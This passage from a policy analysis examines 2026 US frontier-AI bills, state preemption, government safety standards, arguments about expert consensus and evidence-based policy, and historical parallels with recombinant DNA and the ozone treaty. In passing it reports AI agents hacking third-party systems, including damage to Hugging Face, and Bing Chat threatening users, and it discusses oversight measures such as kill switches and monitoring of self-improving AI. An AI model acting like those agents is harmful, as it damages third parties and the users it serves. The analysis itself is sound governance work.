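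Its liability rule would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If such a rule had been in force in July, Hugging Face could presumably have recovered its losses from OpenAI without having to show that OpenAI had been careless. Having to pay for damage gives each developer a reason to find out which safeguards are best, so a regulator doesn't need to know. The rule works less well for a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

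The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, which might include computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A legal order from CAISI would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a voluntary slowdown.

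However, each company would apparently choose its own limits. One developer might promise that its models' scores on a hacking test would not double within three months, while another made the same promise about a test on which its models already scored close to the maximum. CAISI would need the power and expertise to reject the second promise.

Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but the bill could bring in simpler duties, such as incident reporting, sooner.

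### The demand for government standards

Four days after Amodei's September essay, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), lists three requirements for any federal law. The government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. Independent evaluation of advanced models should be mandatory before release and before internal use. Federal law should set a minimum that states can add to.

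The signatories range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They also include the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want much more than safety standards. They could sign the letter because it calls its demands a "minimum threshold" and sets no limit on the pace of development. It also omits the compute threshold, the penalties and the choice of regulator, but it is still specific enough to test a bill against. The June draft does not meet the letter's demand on state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act does, but it lacks binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act seems to meet all three demands.

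In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI, one of the signatories, describes how government standards might work. Private firms could eventually check whether a company follows its safety framework, as auditors in Illinois will, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough.

At first, the government would do all the checking itself. Later, a government examiner and an accredited firm chosen by the developer would both examine each area of risk. If the market matured further, two accredited firms would examine each area, and the government would assign one of them. That would address a weakness of the Illinois audit, in which the company chooses and pays the only auditor.

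ARI's plan also offers a compromise on the power to block models. The government could issue an emergency order without a judge's prior approval, but it would still need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

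The strongest objection to government standards is that the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies. The LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act's new office described CAISI as under-resourced even before its recent departures, which included Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. ARI accepts that developers should contribute their expertise but argues that "input is different from authorship". That distinction would hold only if the regulator had enough experts to recognise when a company's advice was self-serving. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts reduce the need for government staff by relying on private verifiers, but verifiers also need scarce experts, and ARI says no healthy market for their work exists yet.

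### Whether federal law should override the states

Any federal law displaces a state law that directly conflicts with it. The dispute is whether Congress should also stop states from going further. If federal law required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were only a minimum standard, but not if it were a maximum.

The best argument for national rules is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If Illinois required a developer to change how it trains a model, users in Texas would get the changed model too, although nobody in Texas had voted for the requirement. If several states set such requirements, a company might have to satisfy all of them at once or follow the strictest. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, add that the technology is central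 to national security and foreign relations, and conclude that Congress, not the states, must control it. State officials also usually lack the classified information needed to judge whether a model would help a foreign military.

These arguments support action by Congress more clearly than they support a ban on state action. Congress could set national standards and still let states add duties that don't require changes to the model, such as stronger whistleblower protections. The June draft was meant to draw a similar line by pre-empting only state rules on model development.

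Opponents doubted that the states would get enough in return. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft would turn the minimum that state laws now set into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that state lawmakers had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its protections were too weak to justify pre-emption.

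The July bill narrowed the pre-emption but did not end the dispute over it. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill would override. The post calls this "a bold bet", because the federal replacement might not survive a court challenge.

Another risk is a gap between state and federal rules. If a bill combined the June draft's three-year pre-emption with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, and both periods began when it passed, developers would spend the first 18 months under neither the state rules nor most of the federal ones. Nobody has proposed that combination, but negotiators could easily produce it by merging the bills. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state laws lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

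ARI proposes a narrower solution to duplication, in which a company that complied with federal law would automatically satisfy any equivalent or less demanding state requirement. States could still require more. This would spare companies from writing several versions of the same report, but it would not help a company that objects to the Illinois audit itself, which is probably why some businesses would still prefer full pre-emption.

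By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". Obernolte, who had sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, was not formally a sponsor of the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking. The bill may have lost his support because of the change on pre-emption. But not all Republicans want pre-emption. Roy rejected it in June, and Maloy praised the SAFE AI Act because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

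### Rules that large companies can afford

Rivals have reason to be suspicious when the most successful companies in an industry ask for regulation. Unlike most start-ups and developers of openly released models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a demanding certification process would require, and have good connections in Washington. The Next Web reports that critics fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

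The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. The June draft applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the July bill also put its heavier duties on the largest developers. ARI would cover only companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That many operations would cost about $140 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. An ordinary start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would be far below the threshold.

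This answers the complaint for most small companies, but not for those trying to join the leaders. A well-funded new laboratory could cross ARI's threshold with its first large model and then face the same examinations as Google with a much smaller staff. Newer chips also make the same computation cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold would gradually cover smaller companies. ARI's plan requires the regulator to review that threshold regularly, and the plan's spending test would still exempt companies that spend little on training.

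Exemptions also don't address rules whose content favours one business model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply fairly easily, but one that lets people download its model cannot switch off their copies. Unless the duty excluded those copies, it could amount to a ban on open release. Safety may justify such a ban at some level of capability, but legislators should decide on it openly, not impose it as a side effect of a technical requirement.

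Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft made the opposite complaint, that the company had written rules too weak to restrain itself. Both complaints can be true of the same law. For example, requiring hundreds of pages of documentation each year would burden a small rival without stopping a large company from releasing a dangerous model. Government-written standards would reduce both dangers, as long as the regulator also listened to smaller developers. Hassabis's industry-funded body looks more exposed to them, because its main funders would be the companies it most needed to restrain.

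### Agreement among company heads and votes in Congress

The company heads came closest to agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Two days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. But on 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the companies' apparent alignment hid a lack of consensus in Congress.

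The company heads agreed in general that there should be a regulator, but the companies disagreed about the Senate Commerce Committee talks, the only ones in the Senate with a chance of producing a bipartisan bill. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared they would let the industry police itself. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with the companies.

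*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed other senators' proposals: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. It reported that none had a timetable for a vote. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the July FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not count a bipartisan Senate bill among the three serious proposals.

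Congress often takes years to pass a major law, so a few months without one are weak evidence of how much influence the companies have. The content of the bills is better evidence. Bills that followed the companies' plans would probably have called for outside testing under a single national system. The actual bills adopted outside testing and a federal regulator, but they dropped the pre-emption of stronger state laws, and the most ambitious of them added a liability rule that none of the three plans had proposed. The incidents that helped persuade the company heads to ask for regulation also gave legislators a reason not to let the companies design it. Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies’ systems".

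The companies had more influence when they agreed on a particular practice. Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and Altman had promised to do the same. The next day, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and said legislation should require them everywhere. The SAFE AI Act would do this with government employees, who would not need a company's permission to stay.

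*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement from company employees, also led fairly directly to a bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to it. The bill would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors by themselves. Like the statement, the bill would not slow developers down, but it would give the government some of the measurements it would need to decide whether to slow them.

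## When agreement can support a legal duty

Most agreements since 2023 were less useful to legislators than the July 2026 statement from company employees. The table compares the nine cases by who agreed, what they agreed on (the risk, the research, the practice or the law) and how precisely they agreed.

| Case | Who agreed | On what | How precisely | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements | Researchers, public figures and, for the 22-word sentence, three heads of leading developers | The risk; two texts also asked for a pause or ban | Almost no detail | None |
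| International panel reports | Scientists from many countries, with company staff as contributors or reviewers | The evidence on the risk, and the research | Detailed on evidence, no legal limits | None directly |
| Expert surveys | 29 to 272 specialists in each | The risk and many practices | Exact averages for loosely worded measures | None directly |
| Seoul pledge and European code | 16 companies at first in Seoul, 21 for the whole code | The practice | Each company's own thresholds in Seoul; named risks and deadlines in the code | The AI Act's four duties, which the code spells out |
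| California | An expert group, and later Anthropic | The practice, mainly disclosure | Kinds of disclosure, without numbers | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois | Legislators and governors, with support from some in industry | The law | Whole clauses in nearly the same words | RAISE Act and SB 315, from January 2027 |
| Calls to slow development | 1,171 employees, then four company heads | The research, then the practice | No speed, measure or date | None |
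| White House accord | Six companies and the president | The practice | Four layers of checks, no standard for auditors | None |
| Company plans for a regulator | Heads of three developers | The law, in outline | Agreed on outside testing, split on who may block a release | None so far |

The texts with the most famous signatories led to no law. The laws that passed covered practices companies had already written down, usually in their own safety frameworks. This may be because precise agreement is easier to enact, or because companies only write down practices they can accept, so legislators who copy them meet less resistance. The second explanation fits the state bills better, because outside audits were dropped from the bills in California and New York despite being popular with experts. The table is therefore more useful for predicting which duties can pass than for judging which would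 work.

### The argument from agreement to law

People who cite these agreements in support of a law often go straight from the danger to the duty. Written out, their argument needs five premises:

1. Experts and developers agree that a risk is serious.
2. Their agreement is evidence that it is serious, and not just a result of shared interests or shared sources.
3. A particular measure reduces that risk.
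4. A regulator or court can judge whether a company has complied.
5. Compulsion adds enough to what companies do voluntarily to justify its cost.

All five conditions have to hold for the same risk and the same measure. A legislator can't justify a legal duty by combining the seriousness of bioweapons with the ease of enforcing incident reporting for a different risk.

Agreement that the risk is serious is strongest for cyberattacks. Company heads, panel scientists and surveyed specialists all rank them among the greatest dangers, and AI agents have since attacked real systems. Loss of control is much more disputed, as the International AI Safety Report acknowledged.

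The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that the view that HIV causes AIDS can fairly be called a consensus, even though a few scientists deny it. By that standard, Yann LeCun's refusal to sign a statement does not rule out a consensus on extinction risk. But nobody has shown that experts who doubt the risk of losing control are as rare as scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS.

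### When agreement counts as evidence

Miller argues that agreement is good evidence for a claim when knowledge best explains why people agree. We first have to rule out other explanations, such as luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front.

Scientists sometimes present a united front when they disagree. In 1956, leading American geneticists wrote a joint report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. According to the research that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. A rule for recording dissent, like that of the International AI Safety Report, gives readers some protection against hidden disagreement.

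Independence matters because a copied opinion adds no information. If a guru's followers all repeat the guru's view, their agreement is worth no more than the guru's word, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman put it. Suppose an expert who examines a model calls it dangerous 80 per cent of the time if it is dangerous, and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. That expert's warning multiplies the odds of danger by four (80 divided by 20), so even odds become 4 to 1. If a second expert runs separate tests and gives the same warning, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1. But if the second expert just repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many others repeat the warning too.

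Real experts are somewhere in between, and the same few people worked on many of the texts in the table. But Miller objects that Goldman's test is too strict. People who argue with each other and divide the work often reach better conclusions than people working alone, although their views are no longer independent.

Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher whom Miller discusses, looks at groups instead of individuals. If many people agree without coercion, and they don't all share an interest or ideology, knowledge is probably the reason they agree. The 22-word statement of 2023 does fairly well on this test because the rival company heads, university researchers and Chinese professors who signed it have no obvious interest in common.

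Miriam Solomon argues that different biases can push different groups to the same conclusion, which suggests an objection to relying on agreement. A company head may like how powerful a warning about AI makes the company's product sound, a researcher may want grants, and a campaigner may want donors. All three could sign the same warning for reasons unrelated to its truth.

Tucker replies that this would take a lot of coincidence. If each of three separate biases had a 50 per cent chance of producing agreement in its own group, all three groups would agree only one time in eight. Miller doesn't think this answers Solomon, and adds the condition that several kinds of evidence should appear to support the same conclusion. The risk of cyberattacks meets this condition, since hacking competitions, records of criminal attacks and the developers' own incidents all show that AI systems can break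 into software. The argument that AI could cause human extinction relies much more on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

Miller also requires that people mean the same thing by the words they agree on. At the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document with terms such as "reproductive rights", which groups could interpret differently. That helped them act together, but Miller doubts that such a consensus could amount to shared knowledge. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has the same weakness, because two prominent signatories disagreed about whether it was a call for a ban.

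Surveys have a similar problem. Steve Fuller, whose criticism of consensus Miller partly accepts, calls agreement in a poll accidental because pollsters do not check that everyone understood the question the same way. A Delphi study reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### Whether a measure works, and who could tell

People who fear the same danger often propose different remedies. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the assumptions behind five American proposals: OpenAI's account of its own policies, a plan by three civil society groups, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, California's SB 1047 and a framework from members of Congress.

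All five proposals assumed that company disclosures are useful and that safety frameworks and shared information are necessary. They had much less in common on techniques that might reduce the danger directly. Only two or three relied on each of these: preventing the theft of models, marking AI-generated content, tracing harm back to an AI system, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. A proposal that doesn't mention a technique has not necessarily rejected it, so the comparison may exaggerate the disagreement. But Narayanan and colleagues are right to warn legislators against treating people as allies just because they fear the same thing. For example, Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences for frontier models, but SB 1047 did not include them.

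Most survey respondents thought that audits and incident reports would reduce risks if companies carried them out well, which gives some support to the claim that these measures work. The doubts raised in the panel reports about tests before release weaken the case for a duty to test, which is another popular measure.

There may be too few qualified people to enforce a legal duty. Four of the five proposals assumed that government has enough technical talent for tasks such as setting standards, and four assumed that outside auditors have the capacity and access to examine frontier systems. Narayanan and colleagues give reasons to doubt both assumptions, including a shortage of technical workers, auditors who lack independence and badly scoped audit standards.

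The duties that are easiest to enforce tend to reduce risk the least. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but publishing it does not make the model safer. A duty to withhold dangerous models would prevent harm, but a judge enforcing it would have to decide how dangerous a model was, and experts have no agreed way to measure that. California and New York kept only the duty to publish, while under the European code the AI Office reviews each company's judgement of the risk.

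Protecting model weights from theft may be one of the better candidates for a firm legal requirement. The link between theft and danger is clear, because a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen model. An inspector can also test the security by hiring people to try to break in, without first determining what the model could do. However, a law could not yet require the highest level of security.

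### What compulsion adds

A legislature has little reason to require a measure that every company already takes and will keep taking. Companies' record on voluntary promises suggests that such measures are rare. Several companies missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

A legal duty adds little burden for companies that already keep such promises, and at first it changes little. It helps later, if a company wants to stop keeping them or a new competitor never adopts the same practices.

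A legal duty would add most where acting alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, such as in slowing development. A statute could bind every competitor and would avoid most of the antitrust problem. But the other premises for a legal duty are weakest there, because the company heads have not agreed on a speed or a way to measure it, and a badly chosen limit could do great harm. Incident reporting is nearly the opposite case. It is cheap and fairly easy to enforce, but a report comes after the incident, so its main value is the information it gives to others.

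### Evidence before law, or law to get evidence

The dispute about "evidence-based AI policy" is partly about whether a law can be worth passing mainly for the information it produces. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Science, argued that scientific evidence should inform policy and that policy should help to generate it. It said policymakers should explore ways of getting evidence faster where experts disagree about a kind of risk. Eight of the paper's 20 authors had also worked on the report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote for California. They include Rishi Bommasani and all three leaders of the group that wrote the report.

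*Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), suggests that policymakers could also help scientists form a consensus, though it predicts this will be difficult because the AI community is so divided. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the leading role to NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences.

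A 2024 article by many of the same people had already drawn criticism for saying that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can stop legislators from ever getting the evidence.

They gave several reasons why existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that build up across society are harder to study than a model's score on a benchmark. A good record can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, nine successful space shuttle launches led engineers to neglect safety warnings. And companies pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were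 among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, which is a problem for the proposal to have that conference lead a consensus.

Casper and colleagues also compared the demand for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They pointed out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. Readers should have known about those ties, but an author's interests don't make the argument wrong. The critics are not neutral either, since one of them, David Krueger, says he initiated the 22-word statement on extinction.

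Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule now, because the rule will improve that understanding.

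Casper and colleagues list 15 policy goals, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of them would make companies write things down. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers, because an opponent could use the record in court. If the law requires these records, companies can't protect themselves by not keeping them, and they have a reason to make sure the records show careful work. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare one developer's documents with another's. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed did this in February 2025, though SB 1047 would have done something similar.

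The evidence a legislator needs from experts depends on what the law would require. A legislator who wants to ban a product has to show that the ban would reduce a risk, but one who wants companies to disclose their test results only has to show that the results would be informative. Disagreement among experts makes that easier to show. If half of them think a model could help a novice make a pathogen and half do not, the developer's own data may help show who is right.

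One objection to disclosure is that it will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence. A more serious problem is that a legislature could collect reports for ten years and never act on them, and Casper and colleagues do not specify how much evidence would justify forbidding a release.

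By 2025 both sides supported laws that produce evidence, so they were closer than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. The 2024 article would have legislators wait for strong evidence before imposing a major restriction, while Casper and colleagues worry that companies can make such evidence hard to get.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that laboratory bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend such work until scientists had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

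About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting in detail. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued the guidelines that followed. An overwhelming majority of the scientists supported the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards", but they disagreed sharply about which experiments needed which safeguards, and argued until the last hour. Berg then called a vote on the whole provisional statement, over the protest of one scientist who wanted to see the wording first. About four people voted against it, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

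The evening before the vote, lawyers had warned the scientists that they could be sued and that government would insist on a say. By Fredrickson's account, the warning made them determined to stand together and finish what they had begun. The lopsided vote is therefore weaker evidence of shared scientific judgement than it looks, as is the geneticists' report of 1956 for the same reason.

The following day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines of 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and exit showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

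NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance slightly stricter than the guidelines. Time expected a federal law to cover industry laboratories, which had been unregulated until then, but Congress passed no law on the subject.

Before the rules were in place, most scientists agreed only that caution made sense while they found out how great the danger was. Agreement that it was small came later. Scientists at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain would turn into a dangerous germ, and NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

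Frontier AI lacks the funding arrangement that made this work. Private investors pay for the largest models, so no agency can enforce a guideline by stopping a grant. The US government can refuse to buy a company's products, but that is a weaker threat to a company with a billion other users. Rules like those of 1976 would probably need a statute to make them enforceable.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. By 1977 Congress had authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger public health or welfare. The agency did not have to prove harm, as Benedick (2005) stressed in *The Case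 of the Montreal Protocol*. Benedick was the chief US negotiator of the treaty, which governments adopted in Montreal in September 1987.

Part of the industry had accepted limits a year earlier. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate hazard, but it reasoned that limiting emissions would be prudent because science could not yet specify a safe rate of growth and might not do so for decades. An alliance of about 500 American producers and users also accepted international controls that month. European producers remained opposed, and Benedick recalls coming across an official European instruction drafted on a French chemical company's letterhead.

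The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by mid-1999. Governments had settled on a cut between what the main manufacturer and the leading scientists wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a spokeswoman for the manufacturer, DuPont, said the treaty did not need to impose cuts, while Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists, wanted a cut of 95 per cent.

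Industry came to support limits on CFCs after the treaty. In December 1987 the American alliance praised draft federal rules for staying close to the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. In March 1988 an international team found that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later the company called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and says that later revisions, in which business played a key role, made it effective.

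Accounts differ on how uncertain the science was when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick writes that the case for controls rested on unproven theories and that most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone "hole" an anomaly. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that there seemed little doubt that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and that most scientists blamed them for the hole. Benedick, a negotiator, may well remember the decision as bolder than it was. But the measurements that convinced DuPont came after the treaty.

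Agreement on CFCs was easier than agreement on AI for two reasons. First, DuPont had been working on substitutes since the 1970s and patented a process for making one in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In 1986 the company thought it could supply alternatives in volume within about five years, given an incentive. A frontier developer has no comparable substitute for a more capable model. Second, governments could measure CFCs by the tonne, whereas training computation is only a rough proxy for danger.

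Regulators did not have to wait for experts to agree about the size of the danger before adopting the ozone and NIH rules. Under a standard like the one for ozone, Congress could let an AI regulator restrict a model that may reasonably be anticipated to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead have required the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The lower standard would let officials act earlier, but they would also restrict some models that turn out to be harmless, as NIH did with many experiments. NIH's mistake was tolerable partly because the agency could correct it in under four years without a vote in Congress. Governments likewise revised the ozone treaty as evidence arrived, and its list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. By contrast, only the California Legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53.
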